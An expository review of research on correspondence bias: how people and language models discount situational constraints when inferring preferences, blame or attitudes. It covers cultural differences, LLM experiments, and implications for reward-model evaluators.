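*The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2015) turns the argument into a model in which a person's disposition, d, and the situation's pressure, s, both vary by degree. The probability that the person acts is 1/(1 + exp(-(s + d))). Reward models use the same function to turn score differences into predicted choices. For example, a museum visitor with d = 1 donates 73% of the time when nobody is watching (s = 0) and 92% of the time when a watchful attendant raises s to 1.5.

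An observer can use the model to infer a visitor's generosity from a donation. Suppose generosity averages 0 across visitors, with a standard deviation of 1. If a visitor donates with no pressure either way, the observer should estimate their generosity at 0.39. If the visitor donates despite strong pressure not to (s = -3), the estimate should be 0.75. If the visitor donates after an attendant has pleaded that the museum is about to close (s = 3), the estimate should be 0.08, only slightly above average.

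For the Castro essays, the 2022 version of the model assumes that 88% of neutral students would comply with an assignment and that attitudes have a standard deviation of 2.5. It then predicts an attitude gap of about 40 points in the free condition and 25 in the assigned condition. The students who judged the essays gave gaps of 42 and 21, so by this model they discounted for the assignment slightly more than they needed to.

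The match is less impressive because the researchers chose the model's settings, and nobody had asked the students in 1967 what they believed about compliance. Walker and his co-authors don't claim a precise fit, and stress that the model produces partial discounting under almost any plausible assumptions. But someone who corrects too little will also discount partially, so only the size of the discount can distinguish a good reasoner from a biased one, and the size the model predicts depends on the settings.

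A great deal turns on whose compliance the figure describes. The 88% applies to neutral students. In the same model, a student whose attitude is one standard deviation on the anti-Castro side would write the pro-Castro essay only 38% of the time. If committed opponents really do refuse that often, a finished essay is good evidence. The simpler formula shows how much the answer moves, again with q1 at 0.9, q0 at 0.1 and even prior odds:

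| Opponents who would comply | Share of the free gap that is justified |
|---|---|
| 27% | 68% |
| 67% | 22% |
| 85% | 9% |

The first row roughly matches what Sherman's students predicted they would do. The second roughly matches what they did, according to Walker and colleagues' figures, and other psychologists describe compliance in such experiments as nearly universal. Readers who share the students' mistaken prediction could therefore reason correctly and still infer an attitude gap several times too large.

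Jennings distinguishes between an inference that is internally consistent, meaning it follows from what the observer believes, and one that is externally valid, meaning it matches the facts. The evidence that people fail on external validity is fairly direct. In a 1989 study by Glenn Reeder and two colleagues, participants read essays that other participants had actually written under instruction and guessed the writers' attitudes. Their guesses were closer to the positions in the essays than to the attitudes the writers reported.

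People do better on internal consistency, though not perfectly. Forsyth's students thought that about 26% of their peers opposed seatbelts. After reading an assigned essay against seatbelts, they put the chance that its writer opposed them at 54%. That change implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, as if the assignment had dictated the essay only a fifth of the time (with q1 and q0 as before). They also estimated how likely supporters and opponents would be to write such an essay. Those estimates and the base rates together explained 37.5% of the variation in the attitudes they inferred. The likelihood questions came after the attitude question, so some students may have adjusted their answers to fit a judgement they had already made.

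Walker and colleagues accept that their argument would be empty if it depended on assuming that people underestimate situations, since that would only restate the supposed error in terms of probability. Their answer relies on a 1982 experiment by George Quattrone, which reversed the usual task by telling readers the writer's attitude and asking them to judge whether the experimenters had pressured him. Readers inferred some pressure to write in favour of legalising marijuana even when they knew he already supported it. People who always preferred to explain behaviour by character would not infer this, but a good reasoner would, because an attitude, like a situation, rarely guarantees an act.

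Quattrone's result is evidence against the idea that people are drawn to character as such, but not against insufficient correction. Someone who starts with whatever the question asks about and then adjusts too little would overestimate attitudes in the Castro experiment and pressure in Quattrone's. Douglas Krull's findings seem to fit this pattern too. Walker and colleagues also concede in their 2022 paper that two errors could produce the same data as none. Readers might wrongly believe that nobody can refuse an assignment, and then discount less than that belief requires. Walker and colleagues reject this explanation because theirs is simpler, but the Castro data are consistent with both.

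External validity matters most for a learned evaluator. A reward model that drew valid inferences from the false assumption that most people turn down their only job offer would still overrate a reply telling the night-shift worker that they love nights. Checking internal consistency helps locate the fault, because a false assumption about compliance needs a different fix from a failure to use a correct one.

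### From orders to menus

The same reasoning covers constraints that remove an option, such as a missing job offer. If a person values each option k at U_k, a common model of choice gives the probability of picking option B as

P(B) = exp(U_B) / (sum of exp(U_k) over every available option)

If B is the only option, the person chooses it with probability 1 whatever it is worth to them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the choice gives no evidence of preference. If the person picked B over C while A was unavailable, A does not appear in the formula, so the choice is direct evidence only about B against C. An observer who now thinks the person values B more may also think it slightly more likely that they prefer B to A.

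Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people infer preferences by running a model of this kind backwards. In their worked example, each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to a person, with a 40% chance of 2, so its expected value is 1.40. If the person picks candy X over candy A, the expected value of X rises to 1.51. If they pick it over both A and B, it rises to 1.56. The expected value of a candy that was not on offer stays at 1.40.

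In the main experiment, 85 students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one item, X. Each card showed everything the person could have taken. For half the students, the items were candies. For the rest, they were electric shocks, and the students judged how well the person tolerated X instead. The model's ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 is a perfect match. The model was not fitted to the students' answers.

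Five of the cards showed a "choice" with only one option. The students ranked these last, even below cards on which every option contained X, although neither kind of card reveals anything about X. The lack of alternatives seems to have been hard to overlook when the card showed all the available options.

Jern and colleagues also tried ranking the choices by how probable each would be if X were the person's favourite, but this rule did very badly, with a correlation of -0.51 for candies. Someone whose favourite is X is certain to take it when nothing else is available, so the rule ranks a forced choice as the strongest evidence. It uses only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. A judge would make the same mistake if it reasoned that a person who loves nights would take a night job, without considering that a person who hates them would too.

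A second experiment, with 160 people online, examined how rejected options affect the inference. Participants concluded more strongly that a person liked X when the chosen bag contained fewer other candies and when the person had turned down more candies to get it. These two factors conflicted in one comparison, where one person took X with another candy and turned down two bags of two candies, while another took X alone and turned down two bags of one. Participants thought the person who took X alone liked it more, as the model predicted. An earlier theory had identified both factors but gave no way to determine which should matter more.

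These results could be consistent with the essay experiments, because most of the evidence comes from rankings, and a ranking can't show whether people infer too much overall. A student who thought every card showed a stronger liking than it did, including the one-option cards, could still put all 47 in the right order. The tasks also present the constraint differently. Jern's students saw the rejected options drawn beside the chosen one, while Jones and Harris's students saw 200 words of argument under a short exam question. An ordinary message to a chatbot is closer to the essay, because it rarely lists the options the writer rejected.

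### What the person believed and could resist

The formula for menus assumes that people know their options and usually pick the one they value most. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) relaxes both assumptions. Its algorithm finds which combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses best explain a series of choices.

In one of their examples, a man walks through a small town and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. His route makes little sense if the cafe was his goal, but it passes a noodle shop that is closed. If he thought the shop was open, the walk is evidence that he wanted noodles and settled for the cafe. When the researchers asked 40 people to explain his route, they mentioned false beliefs more often than attempts to avoid temptation.

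People can reveal a preference for something they never got. A night-shift worker who applied for ten day jobs and received no offers has given good evidence of preferring days, even though their CV lists only a night job. An evaluator that looks only at the outcome would wrongly infer that the worker prefers nights.

Temptation can mislead an observer in a similar way. The algorithm allows for people who discount delayed rewards so steeply that they abandon their own plans when a treat is close. In another example, someone eats at a donut store twice and at the vegetarian cafe once, reaching the cafe by a longer route that doesn't pass a donut store. Counting choices alone suggests a preference for donuts. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because they seem to have taken the detour to avoid temptation. Whether a nearby donut store counts as a constraint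 is debatable, but the store can lead people with different considered preferences to act alike.

When Evans and colleagues gave 50 people the same three episodes, 54% inferred a preference for the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that many people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most.

The study treats human judgement as the standard for the algorithm, on the grounds that people are good at reading preferences in simple, familiar settings. It lists finding another standard as a priority for further work. Assigned essays clearly need one, because an evaluator that matched the average reader would reproduce any error readers make. The writers' own attitudes would be a better standard, and researchers can record them before assigning sides.

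## Does the bias vary across cultures, and would models inherit the variation?

Many of the best-known essay experiments used American students, and some psychologists have suspected that the bias is mainly Western. Learned evaluators could inherit a cultural difference because they are trained on text and ratings from people in particular places. If readers in Seoul allow for a constraint more than readers in North Carolina do, a model might interpret the same forced choice differently in Korean and in English.

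### Assigned essays in Japan and the United States

In 2002 the psychologists Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama gave 58 American and 49 Japanese students an essay for or against the death penalty. After reading it, the students learned that the writer had not chosen the side. They then estimated the writer's real attitude. Klein and colleagues, who modelled their replication on this study and kept its 15-point scale, give its results:

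| Average attitude inferred | Essay in favour | Essay against | Attitude gap | Gap in standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American students | 10.82 | 3.30 | 7.52 | 2.47 |
| Japanese students | 9.27 | 7.02 | 2.25 | 0.74 |

The 95% confidence interval for the Japanese gap runs from -0.12 to 1.59 standard deviations, so the true gap could be zero or quite large. The two effect sizes differ by 1.73, with a margin of error of roughly 1.3. The groups probably differed, but the study's estimate of the difference is imprecise.

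These figures also seem to describe only half the experiment. Miyamoto and Kitayama varied how diagnostic the essay was, meaning how much it revealed about its writer's attitude despite the assignment. The Americans and the Japanese showed an equally strong bias when the essay was diagnostic. They differed only when it revealed very little. The tests behind the two effect sizes include only about 29 Americans and 25 Japanese, presumably the students given the less diagnostic essay.

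Supporters and opponents of the death penalty who are assigned the same side are about equally likely to write the less diagnostic essay. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and readers should infer little about the writer's view. By this standard, the Japanese students did better than the Americans on that essay. Neither group did better on the more diagnostic essay.

Like the later replication, the study had no free-choice condition, so we can't tell whether the Japanese students made a large allowance for the essay being assigned or inferred little from it because it was weak.

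### No bias, or more correction?

Earlier work had suggested that people in some Asian cultures pay less attention to character. In 1984 Joan Miller asked people in Chicago and in Mysore, India, to describe and explain things that people they knew had done. General dispositions, such as personality traits, made up about 40% of the American adults' reasons but less than 20% of the Hindu adults' reasons. The Hindu adults referred more to roles, relationships and circumstances. Young children in the two countries hardly differed, so the adults had probably learned their way of explaining behaviour.

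In 1994, Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found a similar contrast in how the *New York Times* and the *World Journal*, a Chinese-language newspaper, reported two mass shootings in the United States. One killer was a Chinese graduate student and the other an American postal worker. For both men, the English-language reports gave more weight to character and the Chinese-language reports gave more weight to circumstances. Language models learn from this kind of text, so they could acquire the same difference from it.

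However, neither study measured correspondence bias. Nobody knows the right balance of character and circumstance in explaining a murder, so an explanation that mentions character less is not necessarily more accurate. A reader who rarely explains behaviour by character could still think an assigned essay was sincere.

The cultural findings could mean that people in some cultures don't show the bias, or that people everywhere make the same first inference but East Asians correct it more once the constraint is hard to overlook. In a 1998 study by Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett, Korean and American students both inferred an attitude from an essay when they were only told that the writer had no choice of side. Choi and Nisbett then made the constraint harder to overlook by having students write an assigned essay themselves before judging someone else's. The Koreans' bias fell sharply, but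 the Americans' did not. Jones and Harris also found that writing an assigned speech didn't reduce their students' bias.

In 1999, Douglas Krull and colleagues compared Americans with East Asian participants on assigned essays and the quiz game, and found the bias about equally strong in each group. This is evidence against the claim that the bias is absent in East Asia. But the standard tasks do little to emphasise the constraint, so East Asian participants might still correct for it more than Americans do in other conditions.

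A 2001 experiment by Eric Knowles and colleagues suggests that cultures also differ in how readily people correct for constraints. People in the United States and Hong Kong judged a constrained speaker while distracted. Distraction impaired the Americans' correction, as it had for the students who listened to the abortion speech. The Hong Kong participants kept correcting, perhaps because practice had made it nearly automatic.

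Greater correction is therefore the better-supported claim, though the evidence comes from small studies, mostly of students and mostly comparing Americans with East Asians. The claim does not extend to every culture that psychologists call collectivist. The Philippines usually gets that label, but the Filipino students in Nalipay's study did not detectably discount for the assignment.

### What the large replication could detect

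Klein and colleagues' replication included far more people and countries. They scored each country on how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) it was, and split the samples at the average score. For assigned essays, the attitude gap was 1.81 standard deviations in the WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the less WEIRD ones. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), though the effect itself was significant in every sample.

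The samples varied more than chance would explain on one of the project's tests, but another measure put the variation near zero. The WEIRD split explained almost none of the variation.

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues argue in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024) that Klein and colleagues' project was badly suited to finding cultural differences. Klein and colleagues had labelled the cultural comparison exploratory and had not chosen countries or experiments for it. The split grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden, and South Africa with China and India. It also assigned people the culture of the place where they took part, although nearly 16% were born elsewhere, including 61% at one site in the United Arab Emirates.

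The samples were also culturally similar. About 39% of participants were in the United States, and most of the others were at universities. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured cultural distance from the United States using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. On their index, the average participant came from a country closer to the United States than Germany is. About 91% of samples scored below 0.15, while the most distant countries score roughly 0.3.

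To see what such a project could detect, they simulated thousands of experiments with a typical psychological effect of 0.35 standard deviations. When the effect disappeared in the most distant countries, the WEIRD comparison detected the difference only 28% of the time. When the effect halved there, it detected the difference 4% of the time.

They then reanalysed the real data, replacing the WEIRD split with cultural distance. They defined culture in turn by where participants took part, where they were born and where their hometown was, and also compared participants' countries directly with each other. They found no significant cultural difference in the essay effect in any of these analyses.

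This criticism applies less strongly to the essays than to most of the project's other experiments. The simulations found low power "for all but quite large effect sizes", and the essay effect, at 1.8 standard deviations, was the largest of the 26 that the project measured in this way. The estimates for the two groups of samples are also precise. They rule out a much smaller average gap in the less WEIRD samples, and certainly a difference as large as the one found for Japan in 2002. A large difference could still exist in places that the project barely sampled, or in a few countries whose opposite differences cancel out in the averages.

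The project also did not test whether some people correct more for the constraint, or vary how salient the constraint was between participants. Readers in Korea and the United States could have produced identical gaps in this study and still have differed after writing an assigned essay themselves. Klein and colleagues' result is good evidence that the bias is widespread but provides very little information about what reduces it.

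### Asking models the same questions in two languages

The closest studies of language models concern explanations, as Miller's did. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and in English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent, with more emphasis on relationships and groups, and more holistic, with more weight given to context. According to MIT Sloan, the business school that led the research, answers from ERNIE, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu, shifted in the same way.

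*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes one of the measures, an attribution task in which models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how far personality or the environment had caused it. Giving more weight to the environment counted as more holistic. A model that did so in Chinese might also give more weight to a missing job offer when a user writes in Chinese, but the task did not test this, because it did not compare freely chosen behaviour with assigned behaviour and the models rated causes rather than preferences.

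Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, doubt that the language effect is general. Lu and colleagues had tested two models, with only 12 stories in the attribution task. Sun and Wang wrote 30 new stories, because the original ones were not public, and gave them to eight models in Chinese and English. For each story, a model rated four statements from 1 to 7 and justified its ratings. Averaged across the models, scores in the two languages differed by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

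That average combines effects in opposite directions. Qwen, a Chinese model, scored 0.57 points higher in Chinese. GPT and ERNIE, the two models that Lu and colleagues had tested, each scored about 0.18 lower. The other five models' scores hardly changed. Four of the eight models came from Chinese companies and four from American ones, but the developer's country did not predict how a model's score changed with the language.

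It is hard to tell what Sun and Wang's scores mean for attribution because their tables report averages without separating statements that blame the person from statements that blame the situation. If the average covers all four statements, a model that agreed more readily with any statement in Chinese would score higher even if its attributions stayed the same.

The instructions may also have removed the difference the experiment was meant to detect. Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. If a model already plays a Chinese character when prompted in English, switching the prompt to Chinese has less room to change its answers. Their prompt template also told models not to assume unstated personality traits, and to give a neutral rating when a story lacked evidence. A person who followed those instructions carefully would show less correspondence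 bias in any language.

Sun and Wang's results are a good reason to doubt that every model pays more attention to situations when used in Chinese. They don't show that language never matters, because Sun and Wang used newer models than Lu and colleagues did, with different stories and instructions. Both studies tested chat models that answered questions, not reward models.

### Three predictions about what a model would inherit

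A model's bias could depend on the language of the prompt. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes a similar hypothesis from psychology about bilingual people, that each language prompts them to behave in ways that suit the culture associated with it. For example, Chinese-English bilinguals expressed more positive attitudes to mental health issues when they read a scenario in English. A language model has no upbringing in either culture, but a Chinese prompt could make it draw more on patterns from Chinese text, including ones like those Morris and Peng found in the *World Journal*.

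There is evidence that models inherit cultural variation on political questions. Osmonbekov (2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media had entered training data and could influence such answers. Attribution habits may carry over differently, because state media repeat particular claims about China many times, whereas a habit of explaining behaviour by circumstances is spread thinly across ordinary writing.

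A second possibility is that the model follows its mostly English training text whatever language the user writes in. *Implicit bias in digital health* suggests that a model may have to relate a concept from a less represented language to knowledge it learned mainly from English. An evaluator that did this would treat a Korean night-shift worker's message much as it treats an American's. Its attitude gap would be about the same in both languages, and might resemble the gap among American readers.

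The model could also inherit its annotators' bias. Suppose two reward models start from the same language model, but one is trained on the choices of annotators who overlook the constraint and the other on the choices of annotators who notice it. If the annotators who overlook it prefer the reply saying that night work suits the user, the first model would score that reply higher than the second would. Labels from people like Nalipay's students could therefore produce less discounting than labels from people like Choi and Nisbett's Korean participants. No published study appears to have tested this.

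Comparing models from different countries can't easily separate these explanations. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *AI models as cultural beings* that American and Chinese models largely reflected the norms of the cultures in which they were trained. But a Chinese developer may use both more Chinese text and more Chinese annotators, so either could be responsible for this result.

The human experiments also suggest that a simple bilingual test would not distinguish the three predictions. Americans and East Asians show much the same bias when they read a persuasive essay and one sentence about the assignment, so a model could have the same attitude gap in English and Korean under all three. The predictions differ more when the constraint is prominent.

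Suppose the night-shift worker describes thirty rejected applications for day jobs instead of mentioning in passing that there was no other offer. If the evaluator follows the language of the prompt, the longer account should do more in Korean than in English to weaken its inference that the worker prefers nights. If it follows English text whatever the prompt's language, the longer account should make a similar difference in both languages, perhaps a small one. If it follows its annotators, the result should depend on who compared the replies. The rejected applications are also evidence that the worker prefers days, so a researcher would need to emphasise the constraint without adding that information.

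Translation could create a false difference in any of these tests. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compared seven models' ratings of eight qualities in English and Chinese. Two of the qualities changed meaning in translation. The Chinese for "productive" stressed efficiency rather than output, and the Chinese for "emotionally perceptive" stressed being considerate. Differences between the languages on those two qualities could therefore come from the wording alone.

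A question about preference has the same weakness. If translation turned "likes night work" into something closer to "is willing to do night work", a judge would have good reason to rate someone who took the only job on offer higher. Adding a condition in each language where the worker chooses freely would not fully solve this, because a worker who turned down a day job would get a high rating with either wording.

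## Do language models discount constraints when they judge people?

Researchers have given language models several tasks that resemble the essay experiment, but apparently not the experiment itself. In some tasks, the model infers what a person likes from a choice. In others, it assigns blame or picks an explanation for what happened. Only the first kind of task can show directly whether a constraint weakens an inference about preference. The others provide indirect evidence, even where the studies are much larger.

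### Inferring what someone likes from what they took

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave five language models a test of inferred preference, the candy and electric-shock task that Jern and colleagues had given to students. Each model saw two people's choices at a time and picked the one that more strongly suggested a liking for a particular item, such as black candies. The 47 choices make 1,081 pairs, and the researchers turned each model's answers into a ranking to compare with the students' ranking. They tried two prompts, one asking for an immediate answer and one asking for step-by-step reasoning first.

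| Correlation with the human ranking | Candies, immediate answer | Candies, with reasoning | Shocks, immediate answer | Shocks, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for the five choices with only one option, which the students had ranked last. But a model's overall correlation with the students limits where it can have ranked these forced choices. If a model put them at the top and agreed with the students about the order of everything else, its correlation would be only about 0.43. If it put them in the middle instead, the correlation would be about 0.84. With reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation for candies was 0.97, which is too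 high for either, so it must have ranked most of the forced choices low. Without reasoning, its correlation was 0.65, which is too high for it to have put them at the top, but it could have put them in the middle. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, had a correlation of 0.28, so it could have done either.

The immediate answers may also reflect a shortcut. GPT-4o's immediate ranking of the candy choices had a correlation of 0.59 with the model of inference that best matched the students, but 0.77 with a simpler rule that ranks choices by how improbable they were before the person made them. This rule gets forced choices right, because someone with one option was certain to take it, but it doesn't account for what the options have in common.

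Suppose one worker picks a night job over a day job, and another picks between two night jobs. An observer who didn't know their tastes would give each choice a probability of one half. The rule therefore treats the choices as equally good evidence of a liking for nights, although the second worker could not have avoided nights. In eight of the 47 choices, every option likewise included the item in question. A correlation can't prove that GPT-4o followed the rule, but a judge that did would pass a test with one job offer and fail a test with two night-shift offers.

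The task also made the constraint hard to miss, because the prompt listed every bag of candy and included a reminder that a person with only one bag available had to take it. The night-shift worker's message includes no such reminder.

On the harder shock task, GPT-4o's reasoned ranking correlated at 0.87 with the students' ranking, but at no more than 0.74 with either of the two formal models that best fit human judgement. GPT-4o tended to depart from those models in similar ways to people. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may share some of people's mental shortcuts. If so, reading too much into an assigned essay could be one of them, though their experiment provides no evidence about essays.

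These tests date from April and May 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. The more capable models generally agreed more with people, so current models probably do at least as well.

### Expecting people to choose sensibly

How much a choice reveals about someone's preferences depends on how reliably people pick what they want. To test how reliable models assume people are, Liu and colleagues asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. In a side experiment, GPT-4o's predictions for a monkey were closer to people's actual choices (0.63) than its predictions for men and women of various ages (0.53 to 0.55).

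Expecting people to choose so reliably makes a free choice look like stronger evidence of preference than it is. Suppose two workers can each choose between a night job and a day job. The first prefers nights by one unit of value, and the second prefers days by one unit. In the standard choice model, the first is exp(β) times as likely as the second to take the night job, where β is how reliably people pick the better option. An observer who starts with even odds and sees one of them take the night job should put the probability that this worker prefers nights at 0.73 if β is 1 and 0.95 if β is 3. If the night job is the only offer, the probability stays at 0.50 whatever β is.

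A model that overestimates β would therefore infer too much from free choices but nothing extra from fully forced ones. Its attitude gap in the free condition would grow, so the gap in the assigned condition would look small by comparison. A researcher who reported only the share of the gap that remains in the assigned condition, as the earlier table of human studies does, could mistake this for careful discounting.

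Many constraints, such as an adviser's order, leave some room to refuse. In such cases the same assumption might help. Sherman's students wrongly predicted that most of them would refuse to write against their own views. A model that expects people to do whatever pays would expect more of them to comply, and so should infer less about their views from the finished essays. But this prediction is based on gambling problems, where nobody is under social pressure, and a model might make quite different assumptions about students and their advisers.

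### Working out what else was on offer

Liu's task supplied the options, but most real messages don't. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses the example of Alice and Bob sharing food from a food truck. Sharing might suggest that they are close, but less so if the truck was nearly out of food or they were nearly out of money. An observer has to think of these possibilities before reasoning about what the sharing means. The paper points out that standard tests of such reasoning usually skip this step by listing the alternatives. It calls language models a promising way to supply the missing list, because they have learned from so many descriptions of everyday situations.

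A judge could fail at either stage. It might never consider that a night-shift worker had no day job to turn down, or it might consider this and still infer that the worker prefers nights. Liu's results are encouraging about the second stage, at least for models that reason before answering, but they provide no information about the first.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also measures inferred preference when the restaurants available to a person vary. A language model estimates how likely each action would be under each of several possible preferences, and Bayes' rule combines these estimates to infer the person's preference. The researchers compare this method with asking a language model to infer the preference in one response, and with an exact calculation that uses no language model.

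For the night-shift message, the language model might estimate that 95% of people who like nights and 85% of people who dislike them would accept their only offer. With even starting odds, these estimates give a 53% probability that this worker likes nights. The procedure makes the model consider people who dislike nights as well as people who like them. The exact calculation also provides a standard for the size of an inference, which a ranking can't provide.

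### Essays with and without a choice

In the experiment closest to the essay design, the model reported its own attitude, not another writer's. In *Kernels of selfhood* (2025), Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay on one side of an issue and then state its attitude. The stated attitude moved towards the essay, and moved more when the prompt had given GPT-4o an apparent choice of which essay to write.

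Psychologists usually explain the same pattern in people with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having freely acted against one's own views. But Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people infer their own attitudes much as an outside observer would, from what they did and whether the situation made them do it. On Bem's account, GPT-4o's result would look like partial discounting, in which it treated its essay as weaker evidence of an attitude when it had no choice, but still as some evidence.

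GPT-4o stated its attitude just after writing a series of arguments for one side, and those arguments could have influenced its answer whatever it inferred about their author. This simpler explanation could account for part of the change in attitude, but not for why the apparent choice made a difference. The experiment is therefore some evidence that wording about choice can affect how closely GPT-4o's answers follow an essay it has just written. It does not show whether the same wording would affect GPT-4o's judgement of another writer.

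### Blame for people acting under orders

Yu and colleagues report the largest set of results on people who act under constraint, though they measure responsibility and blame, not preference. Of their 7,639 questions, 4,776 are about stories built from templates and 2,863 are about rewritten posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly.

In one template story, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader chooses building A despite knowing that workers are cleaning inside. A soldier also knows about the workers, but the general doesn't. The strike injures the workers. The model then rates how responsible each of the three people is, and separately how much each is to blame, as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

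Two psychologists rated the same cases independently, and the researchers kept only the questions where both psychologists agreed. Of 32 language models, Grok-4.3 matched the psychologists most often, averaging 58.00% across responsibility and blame questions. Always giving the most common answer would have matched them on about 41% of the responsibility questions. The models were often better at comparing people than at choosing the exact level. For example, a model might correctly blame the soldier less than the platoon leader but rate the soldier's blame "medium" when the psychologists rated it "low".

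These results probably understate what the best current models can do. The models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were smaller, cheaper versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Among the 23 open models, the larger ones agreed more with the psychologists.

An appendix divides the questions by whether the person acted freely or under coercion, orders or pressure. Five of the stronger models show the pattern:

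| Answers matching the psychologists | Responsibility, constrained | Responsibility, free | Blame, constrained | Blame, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.2% | 70.1% | 56.2% | 55.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 56.6% | 66.6% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.0% | 68.4% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 57.1% | 68.6% | 56.1% | 52.5% |
| Step-3.7-flash | 55.3% | 70.1% | 54.6% | 60.0% |

All five matched the psychologists 10 to 15 percentage points less often on the responsibility of constrained people. On blame, the difference was smaller and varied in direction.

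These figures don't show whether the models allowed too little for the constraint, because Yu and colleagues do not report the direction of the errors. If the psychologists rated the soldier's responsibility as "low", the answers "high" and "no" would both count as wrong, although "high" allows too little for his orders and "no" allows too much. The mix of correct answers may also explain some of the difference. "High" was the most common correct answer about responsibility, and it was probably even more common for people who acted freely. A model that often answers "high" would then do better on those people even if it ignored whether they were free.

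The template stories are also a limited test of discounting because each person's role determines whether they acted freely. There is no story in which the same soldier fires the same shell on his own initiative. The essay experiments included such a comparison, but in the template stories the order, the rank and the act all change together.

Results for whole chains of command are similarly hard to interpret, because the questions cover the people who gave the orders as well as those who followed them. All nine models the researchers accessed through commercial interfaces did worse on responsibility in these stories than in stories with neither a chain of command nor a supervisor. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 55.7% to 41.4%, and Grok-4.3 from 51.8% to 48.0%.

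Prompting the models to consider the constraint helped a little. One prompt told them to analyse the person's intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control and obligations before answering. Averaged across all models and both kinds of question, this raised agreement from 40.45% to 41.93%. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 43.13%. The effect varied considerably between models. On blame, the five-part prompt raised Kimi-K2.5's agreement from 51.1% to 58.5% but lowered Grok-4.3's from 60.3% to 59.0%.

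The prompt mentioned voluntariness but didn't say whether the person had acted voluntarily, so each model had to infer that. When the researchers gave a simple hand-written rule the correct values for all five factors, it matched the psychologists on 46.91% of the blame questions, compared with an average of 39.82% for the language models. The rule had an unfair advantage, but its score suggests that knowing the values of the five factors, including whether the person acted voluntarily, helps more than being reminded to consider them.

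### Looking for the constraint inside the model

A wrong answer about the soldier could mean that the model missed his orders, or that it registered them but used them poorly. To investigate, Yu and colleagues examined the internal activity of five small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as it processes text. The researchers recorded these numbers just before the model answered, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from them whether the person in the story had acted voluntarily. For the template stories, they tested each probe on a type of event that was not in its training data.

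At most middle and later layers, the probes beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing for most of the five factors. They identified intention and obligation best, with accuracy close to 90% in the three larger models. Accuracy for voluntariness varied more from model to model. At most layers in the three larger models, the probes also beat a classifier that used only the wording of the story, which makes it less likely that they were just detecting words such as "ordered". They did not beat it consistently in the two smallest models.

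The probes also worked at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Their accuracy there averaged 73.8% across all five factors, compared with 71.1% just before the answer. This matters for reward models, which usually have no written reasoning to draw on. Some information about the constraint may already be present at that point, but the average is not specific to voluntariness, and none of the five models was a reward model.

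Even so, a model can contain information that doesn't influence its answers, so the researchers altered the model's internal numbers, pushing them in the direction the probe linked to voluntary action or in the opposite direction. If the model uses this information as people do, the first change should increase blame and the second should reduce it. A result counted only if the answers to more than half of the questions moved the expected way compared with an unaltered model, with a random change of the same size, and with a change based on a probe trained on scrambled labels.

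Voluntariness passed this test in all five models, but only at some of the intermediate layers. Intention and obligation passed more consistently, at both 60% and 80% of the way through every model. Failing at a layer doesn't show that the model ignores voluntariness there, because the test was strict and counted unchanged answers as failures.

These experiments are good evidence that small language models can register whether someone acted freely, and that this information can affect their verdicts in a sensible direction. They don't show how much an order affects a model's verdicts in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the size of the change. The probes may also have picked up something narrower than constraint. The template stories tie freedom to role, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising subordinates.

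### Judging teammates by what they achieved

Physical strength limits what people can do, so a weak person who contributes little to a team may have tried as hard as possible. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues tested whether language models allow for this. They measured credit, blame and reward, but the results have some bearing on preference, because effort is often a sign of how much someone wants the team to succeed.

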